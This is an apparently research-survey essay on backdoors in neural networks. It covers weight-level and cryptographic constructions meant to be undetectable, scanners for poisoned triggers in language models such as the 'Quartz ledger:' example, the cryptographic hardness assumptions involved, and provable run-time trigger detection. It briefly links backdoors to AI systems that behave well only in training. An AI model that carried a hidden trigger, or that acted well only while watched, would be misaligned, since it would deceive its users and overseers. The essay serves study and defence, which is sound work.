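The attack relies on the fact that any classifier that can tell ships from trucks must represent the difference somewhere. The attacker trains the network with an extra layer just before the output, then finds the direction in that layer that best separates the two classes. The attacker keeps the largest entries of this direction, stretches the layer's weights along it, and merges the layer into the output layer. The delivered network has the usual architecture and differs from the clean version only in its output weights. A faint pattern, optimised separately, then pushes images of ships towards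 the "truck" class.

Eggen and colleagues tested this attack on ResNet18 and a vision transformer, using CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images (blood cells, skin lesions and tissue samples). Across 16 pairs of source and target classes, the attack succeeded on 85–100% of triggered images. The vision transformer lost at most 3 points of accuracy. ResNet18's largest loss was 9 points, on the tissue images, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the loss as negligible.

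They also applied the same triggers to the clean networks, which shows how much of the success came from the backdoor. For one pair of blood cell types, the trigger never worked on the clean transformer but worked 89% of the time on the backdoored one. For cars and trucks, the figures were 91% and 95%, so the trigger was mostly an ordinary adversarial example. On average over the 16 pairs, the backdoor raised the success rate by about 40 percentage points.

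Eggen and colleagues report that no defence removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. They tried pruning (deleting weights), fine-tuning, both together, clipping large weights and adding noise to the weights. They also ran two trigger-reconstruction methods. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 cases, and SmoothInv found effective triggers for the wrong classes as well as the right one.

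The measurements for clipping don't fully support that conclusion. In two ResNet18 models, clipping removed most of the attacker's gain in success rate over the clean network and left a usable classifier. In the model for blood cells, it cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 54%, close to the clean network's 49%, and lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point. In the model for tissue samples, it cut the success rate from 88% to 35%, compared with 27% for the clean network, and lowered accuracy by 3 points.

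Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't prove undetectability for trained networks. They conjecture that no practical test can tell whether a given set of weights contains the stretched direction, because training also produces strong directions. Their direction isn't random, so an inspector who knows the method can estimate it. They also assume that the inspector has no clean network for comparison and can't train one, which makes this inspector much weaker than the one in Goldwasser and colleagues' definition, who can run Train many times. The conjecture also depends on stretching the weights only slightly, and they don't know how slight the stretch must be. In one test, the network kept full accuracy at the weakest setting, but the backdoor worked on only 24% of triggered images. At a setting ten times stronger, it worked on 97%.

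### Scanning language models for ordinary triggers

Backdoors in language models usually come from data poisoning, which doesn't guarantee that they stay hidden. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example in which a model is trained to answer questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, such as Quito for the capital of Peru. An attacker alters some of the training examples by putting the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changing the answer to agree with the user. The trained model then answers correctly unless the phrase appears.

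Scanners find many backdoors like this. The best recent figures come from a Microsoft scanner called *Trigger in the Haystack*, which gets the model to reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised, looks for recurring strings, and tests which of them change the model's behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it caught 36 of 41 models (88%) with a fixed malicious response and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none. When the malicious behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies more than a fixed response, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

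Other methods are less reliable at identifying the planted phrase. *ToxScreen* (2026) describes a search that tries candidate words one at a time and ranks them by how often they set off the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Related phrases can also set off the behaviour, which is part of the difficulty. In a model whose planted trigger was "Joe Biden", the phrases "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" worked up to 97% of the time.

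An inspector who only wants to know whether a model is safe to use may not need to find the planted trigger. The search in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found mostly garbled strings that did not resemble the planted triggers. On 712 harmful questions, the average success rate of these strings was less than 5% below that of the planted triggers, and on several models the strings worked better.

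Without access to the weights, the search is much slower. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports tests on six backdoored models in which each answer became the next prompt. This set off the backdoor in 2.16% of steps, compared with 0.83% when the tester repeated the same prompt. In one model, neither method found the backdoor.

All these tests use backdoors that are fairly easy to look for. Reese and colleagues describe a large test of a scanner called BAIT in which every poisoned model had one random sentence as its trigger and another as its response. The method in *Trigger in the Haystack* may miss triggers that vary with the context, or backdoors that an attacker has trained not to respond to inputs that only nearly match the trigger.

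The scanners also depend on side effects of learning from examples, such as memorised text and related phrases that happen to trigger the backdoor, and a backdoor that checks for a signature produces neither. Eggen and colleagues cite a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer language model. An inspector with access to every weight may be able to recognise the added functions, but no efficient search can find an input that activates the backdoor.

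## The hardness assumptions behind undetectability

Nobody has proved that any of the problems behind these backdoors is hard, and such proofs are a long way off. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), nobody has even shown that some problem in NP (the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check) needs circuits whose size grows faster than linearly with the input. Confidence in an assumption comes from skilled people trying and failing to break it, and far more people have tried to break some of the assumptions below than others.

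| Construction | What it assumes | If the assumption fails | How well tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature verifier | One-way functions | Anyone who can read the verification key can make triggers | Very well; nearly all cryptography needs it |
| Cosine features | CLWE, which is hard if worst-case lattice problems are | An inspector can recognise the altered weights | Well; decades of attacks on lattices |
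| Random ReLU features | Sparse PCA, supported by planted clique | An inspector can recognise the altered weights | Fairly well; theorists have studied planted clique since the 1990s, but little deployed cryptography depends on it |
| Trained image classifiers with added noise | Sparse PCA | An inspector with the original weights can recognise the altered layer | As above |
| Sign vector in a deep network | Nothing for hiding; CLWE for exclusive use | The backdoor stays hidden, but outsiders may find collisions as good as the key holder's | As for cosine features |
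| Obfuscated network | iO and one-way functions | An inspector may be able to find the planted check | Least; the first construction from well-studied assumptions dates from 2021 |

The signature backdoor needs only some one-way function to exist, so it would still be possible if any particular signature scheme were broken. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. A seller who had planned to use HAWK could switch to another scheme. The backdoor that Kalavasis and colleagues construct relies on iO, however, and they leave open whether a weaker assumption would suffice.

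Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who welcomes AI cryptanalysis unless it undermines all the hard problems or we live in "Minicrypt". This is Russell Impagliazzo's name for a possible world with one-way functions but no public-key encryption. Signature backdoors would still be possible there. The lattice assumptions would fail because they yield public-key encryption, and iO would fail because it does the same when combined with one-way functions. The planted clique conjecture might also fail. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) builds public-key encryption from it and a second assumption about noisy linear equations, so at least one of the two would be false in Minicrypt.

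### Efficient attacks and merely faster ones

The proofs rule out detectors that run in polynomial time, but slower attacks can still exist. One has been known for planted clique from the start. A clique is a group of points that are all joined to one another, and the largest clique in a random graph on $n$ points usually has about $2\log_2 n$ points. Listing all the cliques therefore reveals a larger planted one. The list has about $n^{c\log n}$ entries for some constant $c$, which is quasi-polynomial: it grows faster than any polynomial but much slower than $2^n$.

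A random graph with 1,000 points contains about 300 billion cliques, few enough for an ordinary computer to list. With a million points the number is above $10^{47}$, so a seller can defeat an attack that lists every clique by using a larger graph. If a better algorithm halved the exponent, the seller would need about 300 million points instead of a million for the same protection. That could make the backdoor impractical, but the conjecture would still be true.

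If an algorithm could solve planted clique in $n^3$ steps, however, no choice of $n$ would protect the backdoor. The seller needs about $n^2$ steps to write down the graph, so the inspector would need only about $n$ times as much work as the seller. Sparse PCA might still be hard, because the known proof shows only that it is hard if planted clique is hard, not the reverse.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

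The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. It held that any algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for $n$ variables, for some constant $c>0$. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, apart from a polynomial factor, as

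$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})} .$$

The exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of $n$, but very slowly. Ignoring constants, it is about $0.97n$ for a million variables and still $0.66n$ for $2^{100}$ variables. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that the exponent stays above $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ for every constant $\varepsilon>0$, so an older and weaker hypothesis from 1990 may still be true.

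None of the backdoor proofs assumes ETH. The new algorithm is also little help in inverting one-way functions in general. To invert one through 3-SAT, an attacker needs roughly one variable for each gate in its circuit. A function with a 256-bit input and $256^2$ gates becomes a problem with 65,536 variables, so the algorithm would have to cut the exponent by a factor of 256 to match trying every input. Fortnow notes that converting Subset Sum or the Traveling Salesman problem to 3-SAT also adds too many variables for the algorithm to help.

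The refutation removes some indirect support for the planted clique conjecture. ETH implied that no algorithm could find a clique of size $k$ much faster than the obvious search, which takes $n^{O(k)}$ steps. But the conjecture is about random graphs, so it never followed from this result about the hardest graphs.

The assumptions behind iO are stronger than the others. Security proofs for iO typically compare two programs one input at a time. For $n$-bit inputs this takes $2^n$ comparisons, so an attacker's advantage in each must be smaller than $2^{-n}$. Jain, Lin and Sahai therefore assumed *subexponential* hardness. *Unconditional Quantum PAC Learning Advantage in the Large Error Regime* (2026) defines this for one-way functions as the existence of a constant $\varepsilon>0$ such that every attack running in time $2^{\lambda^{\varepsilon}}$ fails, except with negligible probability, where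 $\lambda$ is the key length. To cover $2^n$ comparisons, $\lambda$ has to be about $n^{1/\varepsilon}$. For 100-bit inputs, that is 10,000 if $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$ and 100 million if $\varepsilon=\tfrac14$.

The new algorithm applies directly to one ingredient of the 2021 construction, a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits. Each output bit is a condition on a few variables, so finding the seed is a satisfiability problem with one variable per seed bit and no others. The algorithm therefore refutes any assumption that such a generator resists attacks taking $2^{c\lambda}$ steps. But iO requires only that the generator resist attacks taking $2^{\lambda^{\varepsilon}}$ steps for some $\varepsilon>0$, and for any $\varepsilon<1$ the algorithm's running time eventually exceeds that bound.

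So the proof of iO still holds, but it would fail if an algorithm solved 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{o(1)}}$, because, as Fortnow notes, that would give subexponential algorithms for all of NP. Even then, undetectability against polynomial-time inspectors could still hold for the other constructions.

Researchers have already applied the new method to cryptography. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, had ChatGPT write a derivation that applies it to certain kinds of LWE. The attack takes about $2^{N/\sqrt{\log N}}$ steps for an encoded problem of size $N$, and the derivation gives no practical size at which the attack would be useful. kjfriedo's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a Slovak news item, reports that researchers in Bochum have a subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms on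 elliptic curves, the problem that protects elliptic-curve keys. If that speedup has the same form, it is also compatible with some positive $\varepsilon$.

### The attacks on lattices and deployed cryptography

In November 2026, Anthropic shared with cryptographers a quantum algorithm that attacks lattices with a special algebraic structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, $n^{O(\log n)}$, when the number of structured components stays fixed. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that designers use such structure to make encryption more efficient, and that the best practical attacks do not use it.

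The cosine and sign-vector backdoors rely on lattices without this structure. Anthropic found no better attack on those, quantum or classical, and CIRG counts its other results as evidence in their favour. The episode therefore somewhat strengthened the case for the assumption behind the backdoors. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, gives a separate algorithm that does apply to LWE without structure, and proves that it runs in time $2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$ for some ranges of noise and modulus. Since $\ln\ln n$ is only 2.6 at $n$ = one million, this is still very nearly exponential.

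Then, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not named the algorithms. They said in a joint statement that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. In July, Bogdanov and colleagues had written that nobody expected neural networks to compromise a standardised cryptographic scheme. That expectation now looks wrong, though the lattice problems behind their proof are unaffected.

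int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) concludes from hints and second-hand reports that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, is weaker than people thought, but notes that no public paper explains how. On 7 December, EconoTimes' *StarkWare CEO Warns Potential Algorithm Could Threaten 256-Bit Elliptic-Curve Systems* (2026) reported an unconfirmed estimate by Eli Ben-Sasson, the head of a blockchain company, that an attack might take about $n^{1/3}$ steps. If $n$ is the number of points on the curve, breaking a 256-bit curve would take about $2^{85}$ steps instead of $2^{128}$. This would be serious for existing keys, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially with key length, and a 384-bit curve would restore the old margin.

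An attack on elliptic curves could affect two of the backdoors. Ed25519 is an elliptic-curve scheme, so if an attack broke its curve, anyone who found the verification key in a model's weights could compute the signing key and take over the backdoor. Snoogle could use a safer scheme in its next model but couldn't replace the key in models it had already delivered. The safer schemes also need more room for the trigger. Ed25519's 512-bit signatures fit easily into a photograph, but a Dilithium2 signature is about 38 times as long.

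The other is the obfuscated network. The 2021 iO construction also uses pairings, which are maps that combine two points on an elliptic curve into a single value. The assurance about post-quantum standards doesn't cover pairings, and int08h lists them among the things whose safety is now in question. A large quantum computer would break them in any case. A polynomial-time attack on pairings would remove the basis for this version of iO, but an $n^{1/3}$ attack would only make the obfuscated programs larger.

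A good hardness assumption also doesn't protect a badly constructed scheme. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to break eight published constructions, and in every case the flaw was in the construction rather than the underlying assumption.

### If P equalled NP

If P = NP, any solution that can be checked efficiently can also be found efficiently. White-box inspectors could then defeat every construction that relies on computational undetectability. For a cosine network, an inspector could efficiently find the backdoor key, because a candidate key is easy to check against the first-layer weights.

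For an obfuscated network, the inspector would look for two inputs with the same high-order bits but different outputs. The clean circuit ignores the low-order bits, so only a planted check could produce such a pair. iO would still exist, because an obfuscator that otherwise needs unlimited time would become efficient. But the proof would fail because there would be no one-way functions, so no pseudorandom generator could hide the check.

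The same holds for backdoors that nobody has invented yet. Oded Goldreich showed in 1990 that if two easily sampled distributions are statistically far apart but computationally indistinguishable, then one-way functions exist. If they don't exist, a backdoor that no efficient white-box inspector can detect must also be statistically hidden.

Black-box inspectors would gain much less, because the checksum backdoor limits what they can learn from each query, however much computing power they have. It would stay hidden from anyone limited to polynomially many queries. Non-replicability would become true but useless, because anyone with the model's code could find nearby inputs that produce different answers, so seeing someone else's triggers wouldn't help.

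Statistical undetectability would not change, because total variation distance doesn't depend on what is easy to compute. The sign-vector backdoor would stay as well hidden as before, but outsiders could match the key holder, so its strength would fall to 1 or less. A developer's proof of having trained the model would also lose its value, since anyone could produce one.

To secure these backdoors, a seller needs random instances of an NP problem to be hard. A proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough, because it would show only that some instances are hard.

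### Asymptotic proofs and real networks

"Efficient" describes how running time grows with input size, so an efficient algorithm can still be too slow to use at a particular size. If the algorithm that proved P = NP took $n^{100}$ steps, a problem of size 1,000 would take $10^{300}$ steps, and the algorithm would not threaten any backdoor in use. The ETH refutation is nearly as impractical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that its algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. CIRG estimates that Anthropic's quantum attack on the smallest keys in the US lattice standards would take far more than $2^{1000}$ operations.

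In the backdoor constructions, the gap between theory and practice often helps the inspector. A cosine network with 10,000 inputs and a key spread over 100 of them relies on the hardness of a lattice problem in about 100 dimensions, which cryptanalysts can often solve. The smallest version of ML-KEM, the US standard for exchanging keys, uses 512 dimensions, though the comparison is rough because the problems aren't identical. A key with 512 nonzero coordinates would need about 262,000 inputs if its size is the square root of the input size, and a colour image of 300 by 300 pixels is large enough for that. If the seller makes the key only the fourth root of the input size, the network needs about 69 billion inputs.

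The proofs also lose some security when they convert a detector into a lattice algorithm. Suppose, for illustration, that the conversion multiplies the running time by $n^{10}$. At $n=512$ that factor is $2^{90}$, so a detector that took a feasible $2^{40}$ steps would yield a lattice algorithm that took $2^{130}$. An algorithm that slow wouldn't contradict the hardness assumption at this size, so the proof couldn't rule out the detector. A seller would have to increase $n$ until the resulting lattice algorithm was faster than every known attack, or else trust the backdoor at a size the proof doesn't cover.

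The reduction for the signature construction loses very little security. It turns a backdoor detector into a signature forger using little more computation than training one model takes, and cryptographers publish concrete security estimates for the signature schemes.

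## Detecting a trigger when it is used

If those assumptions hold, the bank can't tell by studying the classifier whether Snoogle planted a backdoor. But the backdoor does no harm until a customer submits a triggered application, and at that moment the bank has the trigger too. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider run-time detection, in which a defender looks at a model together with one input and decides whether that input is a trigger. A bank that can do this can send suspicious applications to a human and let the classifier handle the rest, without having to determine whether the classifier is clean.

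The undetectability theorems don't rule out detecting a trigger when it is used, because their inspectors never receive a triggered input. Against the simplest signature backdoor, for example, the bank could run the verifier from the model's file on each application and see whether it accepts. Waiting for the input can also help against ordinary adversarial attacks. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some tasks with many valid answers, a defence that computes after seeing the input can beat every defence that publishes a fixed model in advance.

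### The game

The game uses functions that map $n$-bit strings to 0 or 1. Both players know the class $\mathcal F$ that the functions come from, such as all networks with a given architecture, and the attacker also knows the defender's method. A neutral referee makes the random choices.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal D$ over inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal F$.
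2. The referee draws the trigger $x^*$ at random from $\mathcal D$ and shows it to the attacker.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$.
4. The referee tosses a fair coin and hands the defender either $f$ with a fresh random input $x$, or $f^*$ with $x^*$.
5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The backdoored function has to be *$\varepsilon$-valid*, which means that

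$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[f^*(x)\ne f(x)\bigr]\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*)\ne f(x^*).$$

A valid backdoored function gives a different answer from the original on the trigger, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall. The defender wins by accepting the original pair or rejecting the backdoored one, which guessing does half the time. The defender also wins automatically if the attacker's function isn't valid. The class is *$\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$* if some detection method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

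The defender has white-box access to one function, knows $\varepsilon$, and can draw more inputs from $\mathcal D$, but cannot compare the two functions. In the bank's case, Snoogle first settles on a classifier, then learns the name of one randomly chosen applicant and alters the classifier to reverse that applicant's result while changing at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all results.

Because $x$ and $x^*$ come from the same distribution, the trigger looks like any other input. The defender can't win by rejecting odd-looking applications.

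### Why the trigger must be random

The attacker must choose $f$ before seeing the trigger $x^*$. Otherwise, the attacker could exploit functions that output 1 on exactly one string, for which the same change can count as planting a backdoor or as removing one. Suppose $\mathcal D$ is uniform and the attacker sees $x^*$ first. The attacker picks the $f$ that outputs 1 only on $x^*$, and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 only on some other random string. These functions differ on only two strings, so $f^*$ is valid even for a tiny $\varepsilon$.

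In both cases, the defender now sees the same thing, a function that outputs 1 on one random string, together with an unrelated random input. Even with unlimited computation, the defender wins only half the time.

In the actual game, the attacker has to commit to $f$ before the referee draws the trigger. Suppose $f$ outputs 1 only on the string $a$. The trigger is almost certainly a different string, on which $f$ outputs 0. The attacker then has to use the only function in the class that outputs 1 on the trigger, so the defender can reject whenever the output is 1. This fails only when the referee draws $a$, which has a probability of about one in a million for 20-bit strings.

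Fixing $f$ first wouldn't be enough if the attacker could then choose the trigger. The attacker would choose $a$ and hand over a function that outputs 1 on a different random string, which brings back the first situation. The trigger must therefore be random, and the referee must draw it after the attacker has fixed $f$.

### VC dimension and the theorem

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class is. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs with zeros and ones, some function in the class produces those labels. The *VC dimension* (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set the class shatters. The class of functions that output 1 on exactly one string has VC dimension 1, because none of them outputs 1 on two strings. A loan classifier might give points for each of 99 yes-or-no answers and approve applications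 that score above a threshold. The class of all such classifiers has VC dimension 100. The number of examples needed to learn a function grows with the VC dimension of its class.

Christiano and colleagues proved that, if the class has VC dimension $d$ and neither player has any limit on computation, the best confidence the defender can achieve is

$$\max\bigl(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\bigr),$$

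where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Confidence therefore tends to 1 exactly when $\varepsilon$ becomes small compared with $1/d$. The proof also gives explicit limits. The best defender's failure probability is at most $15d\varepsilon$ and at least $\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon$, unless these exceed one half, in which case guessing does as well.

### Relearning the function and voting

The defender would like to know what the original function answers on the suspect input. If that differs from the answer of the function in hand, the input is a trigger. The detector estimates the original answer by relearning the function from examples:

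1. Draw $m-1$ fresh inputs from $\mathcal D$ and label them by running the function in hand.
2. Use only these examples to predict the label of the suspect input.
3. Repeat with new examples, $r$ times in all.
4. Reject if more than half of the predictions differ from the function's actual answer.

The prediction method, published by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994, is wrong on a random input with probability at most $d/m$.

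If the function is backdoored, a small enough sample will probably miss every input on which the attacker changed the answer. The sample's labels then all match the original function, so the prediction is probably the original answer, which conflicts with the backdoored one. A larger sample gives better predictions but is more likely to include an altered input. The detector sets the sample size $m$ just above $1/(5\varepsilon)$, which keeps the chance of including one at or below a fifth. Each vote uses a fresh sample, so with enough votes the contaminated samples will almost certainly remain a minority.

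*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's account of its own work, describes relearning as a form of regularisation. When $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, the attacker has to use a "strange" function, and relearning replaces it with a more normal one nearby.

The detector runs the function but never reads its weights, so obfuscating the mechanism doesn't protect the attacker from a defender with unlimited computation. However, the 1994 prediction method takes exponential time, and obfuscation can help the attacker against a defender limited to efficient algorithms.

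### A case with VC dimension 100

If Snoogle may change at most one result in a million in the points-based loan classifier with $d=100$, the detector uses samples of 200,000 applications. Each prediction is then wrong on a random application with probability at most 0.05%.

Voting doesn't eliminate these errors, because every vote is on the same application, and some applications may be hard to predict from any sample. But if 0.05% of votes are wrong on average, then by Markov's inequality the majority is wrong for at most 0.1% of applications. This bounds the failure probability when the classifier is the original.

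If the classifier is backdoored, up to a fifth of the samples may contain an altered application. For half the votes to be wrong, at least a quarter must come from prediction errors or at least a quarter from contaminated samples. Markov's inequality limits the probability of that many prediction errors to 0.2%. Because the samples are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of that much contamination to $e^{-r/200}$ for $r$ votes, which is below 0.005% for 2,000 votes. The coin makes a clean and a backdoored classifier equally likely, so the overall failure probability is at most about 0.15%.

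The bank would run the classifier on 400 million applications to get this guarantee. It wouldn't need to know the right decisions for them, since the classifier supplies the labels. With a single prediction instead of a vote, the best sample size would be about 14,000, and the same kind of calculation would guarantee a failure probability of at most about 1.4%.

The guarantee changes quickly with $\varepsilon$. These are the figures for $d=100$:

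| Share of results the attacker may change | Sample size per vote | Detector's failure probability, at most | Any detector's failure probability, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-8}$ | 20,000,000 | 0.0015% | 0.00005% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 200,000 | 0.15% | 0.005% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 2,000 | 15% | 0.5% |
| $10^{-2}$ | 20 | 50% (guessing) | 49.5% |

When a backdoor affects fewer inputs, random testing is less likely to find it, but the defender can relearn from larger samples without including affected inputs, which makes the triggers easier to recognise.

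The bank cannot directly measure $\varepsilon$ because it never sees the original classifier, so it has to assume an upper limit. If Snoogle changed more results than that, too many samples would contain altered applications, and the vote could give the wrong answer.

The coin toss also makes detection easier in the game than in a bank's daily work, where triggers would be rare. Among a million honest applications, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 alarms. A single triggered application would very probably be flagged too, but a human reviewer would still have to pick it out from the false alarms.

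### What the attacker can always achieve

For the other half of the theorem, the attacker uses a shattered set of $d$ inputs. One of these, $s$, is common, and each of the other $d-1$ has probability $\varepsilon$. In the example, $s$ appears 99.99% of the time and the 99 rare inputs each appear once in a million draws. The attacker labels the rare inputs with coin tosses and sets $f(s)=0$. Some function in the class has these labels, because the class shatters the set.

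If the trigger is one of the rare inputs, the attacker flips only its label. This changes the labels on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the distribution, so the result is valid. Random labels are still random after one is flipped, so the defender sees a random labelling and a random rare input whether or not there is a backdoor. Relearning doesn't help because the other labels carry no information about this one, so the defender has to guess and is wrong half the time.

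If the trigger is $s$, flipping its label would change far too many results, so the attacker has no valid move and loses. The defender's failure probability is therefore half the probability of drawing a rare input, or $\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon$.

### The same method against poisoned data

Christiano and colleagues adapted the voting method from work on data poisoning. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who knows which input the learner must classify and can replace a fraction $\eta$ of the training examples to make the learner fail on it. The lowest error the learner can achieve is proportional to $d\eta$. In the backdoor game, the altered function corresponds to the poisoned data because it gives wrong labels for at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs.

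Both results assume that some function in the class gives all the correct labels. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) dropped that assumption and found that poisoning then adds an error of about $\sqrt{d\eta}$, up to logarithmic factors. For $d=100$ and $\eta=10^{-6}$, ignoring constants, that is 1% instead of 0.01%. The paper didn't study backdoors in a finished model, but its result suggests that the bank could do much worse if it relearned Snoogle's classifier with a simpler kind of model that could only approximate it.

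### Sampling a nearby function

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues describe a second detector that doesn't relearn anything. It draws one function $h$ at random from the neighbourhood of the function in hand, $f'$, and rejects if the two disagree on the suspect input. The probability of drawing $h$ is proportional to

$$P(h)\,e^{-m\,|h-f'|},$$

where $|h-f'|$ is the fraction of inputs on which the functions disagree and $P$ is a suitably chosen prior distribution over the class. Physicists call this form a Boltzmann distribution. With $m$ equal to one million, a function that disagrees with $f'$ on one input in a million keeps 37% of its prior weight, and one that disagrees on ten in a million keeps 0.005%.

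The method works because the neighbourhoods of $f$ and $f^*$ overlap heavily. Moving the centre from one to the other changes the probability of drawing any $h$ by a factor of at most $e^{2m\varepsilon}$, or about 7.4 when $m=1/\varepsilon$. If functions drawn near $f$ rarely depart from the original answer on a given input, functions drawn near $f^*$ rarely do either, even when that input is the trigger.

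The bound on the failure probability is worse than for voting by a factor of about $\log(1/d\varepsilon)$, which is 9 in the loan example. Even so, Christiano and colleagues think this approach is more promising for real models. It needs one draw instead of many rounds of learning, and a defender might approximate that draw by adding random noise to the existing network's weights. They also hope it could detect strange behaviour already in the original function.

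### Large networks

The theorem's requirements are hard for a defender to meet when the network is large. For ReLU networks with $W$ weights in $L$ layers, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) showed in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the largest possible VC dimension grows roughly like $WL\log W$. Finite precision also limits the VC dimension. A million 32-bit weights can take at most $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ combinations of values, so the VC dimension can't exceed 32 million. At 32 million, the defender would need an $\varepsilon$ of about $2\times10^{-11}$ and a sample of ten billion inputs for every vote to guarantee a failure probability of 1%.

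ARC points out that VC bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks, which usually learn from far fewer examples than the bounds require. A detector based on learning would also need fewer examples. But most users of a large language model could not retrain it even once to check a single prompt.

Comparing the suspect model with a model that already exists takes less compute. *SpecGuard* (2026) does this for language models that use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes the next words and the large model accepts or rejects them. The operator records how often the large model accepts proposals on ordinary traffic and looks for departures from that rate. This needs no extra model calls, because accepting or rejecting proposals is already part of decoding. In its main setting, however, the method assumes that the draft model is clean, whereas relearning derives its comparison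 from the suspect model itself.

If the attacker poisoned the training data, a defender could also relearn the trigger rule from examples, but Kaneko's theorem about this assumes the examples are correctly labelled. Kaneko also tested labels that a real defender could obtain, using language models whose backdoor activated only when a prompt contained every phrase on a secret list. A trigger-reconstruction method proposed prompts, and the defender labelled each one by whether the model misbehaved. For lists of three to eight phrases, learning from these labels took roughly three times as many examples as learning from correct ones. With ten phrases, most runs had not reached 95% accuracy after 10,000 examples. In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker chooses the function directly, and the defender has no known triggers to learn from.

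### What the random trigger gives away

For function classes with a small enough VC dimension, a defender with unlimited computation has a guarantee that requires no hardness assumption and holds however the attacker altered the function. The guarantee applies only when the attacker does not control the trigger.

The proof relies on the trigger being random when it uses the predictor's error rate. In the loan example, the 0.05% bound applies to the average error over random applications, so the predictor could be wrong every time on one application in 2,000 and right on all the others. A random trigger is unlikely to be one of the applications it gets wrong, but an attacker who could choose the trigger would look for one.

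Real attackers choose their inputs. Snoogle's customers edit their own applications, and an application with a valid signature would practically never turn up by chance. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the triggers of the signature backdoor. A relearned classifier might well ignore the signature and give the ordinary answer, which would expose the trigger, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will behave this way on unfamiliar inputs.

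The attacker in this game also has an advantage that Snoogle lacks, because it sees the trigger before writing the backdoored function and can tailor the function to that single input. Snoogle has to deliver its classifier before it knows who its customers will be, and needs a backdoor that works for all of them.

ARC describes the random trigger as a simple stand-in for whatever distinguishes a backdoored model from an original one. It devised the game partly as an analogy for AI systems that behave well only during training. In such systems, nothing would make the trigger random. ARC suggests other ways to restrict the attacker. One is to let the attacker choose the trigger, but only from inputs that meet a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. Another is to require that the original function be learned from a dataset. If the attacker may alter part of that dataset, this becomes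 data poisoning.

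## Which kinds of model can be defended efficiently

The relearn-and-vote detector works against any attacker when the VC dimension is small enough, but its prediction method takes exponential time, which is too slow for a bank with applicants waiting. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask which classes of functions still have a good detector when the defender must be efficient.

A class is *efficiently defendable* if there is a polynomial $p$ such that, for every $\delta>0$ and every $\varepsilon<1/p(n,1/\delta)$, some detector wins the game with probability at least $1-\delta$ in time polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of outputs the attacker may change. The limit on it is necessary because even a defender with unlimited time can only guess once $\varepsilon$ gets close to one over the VC dimension.

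### Learnable classes

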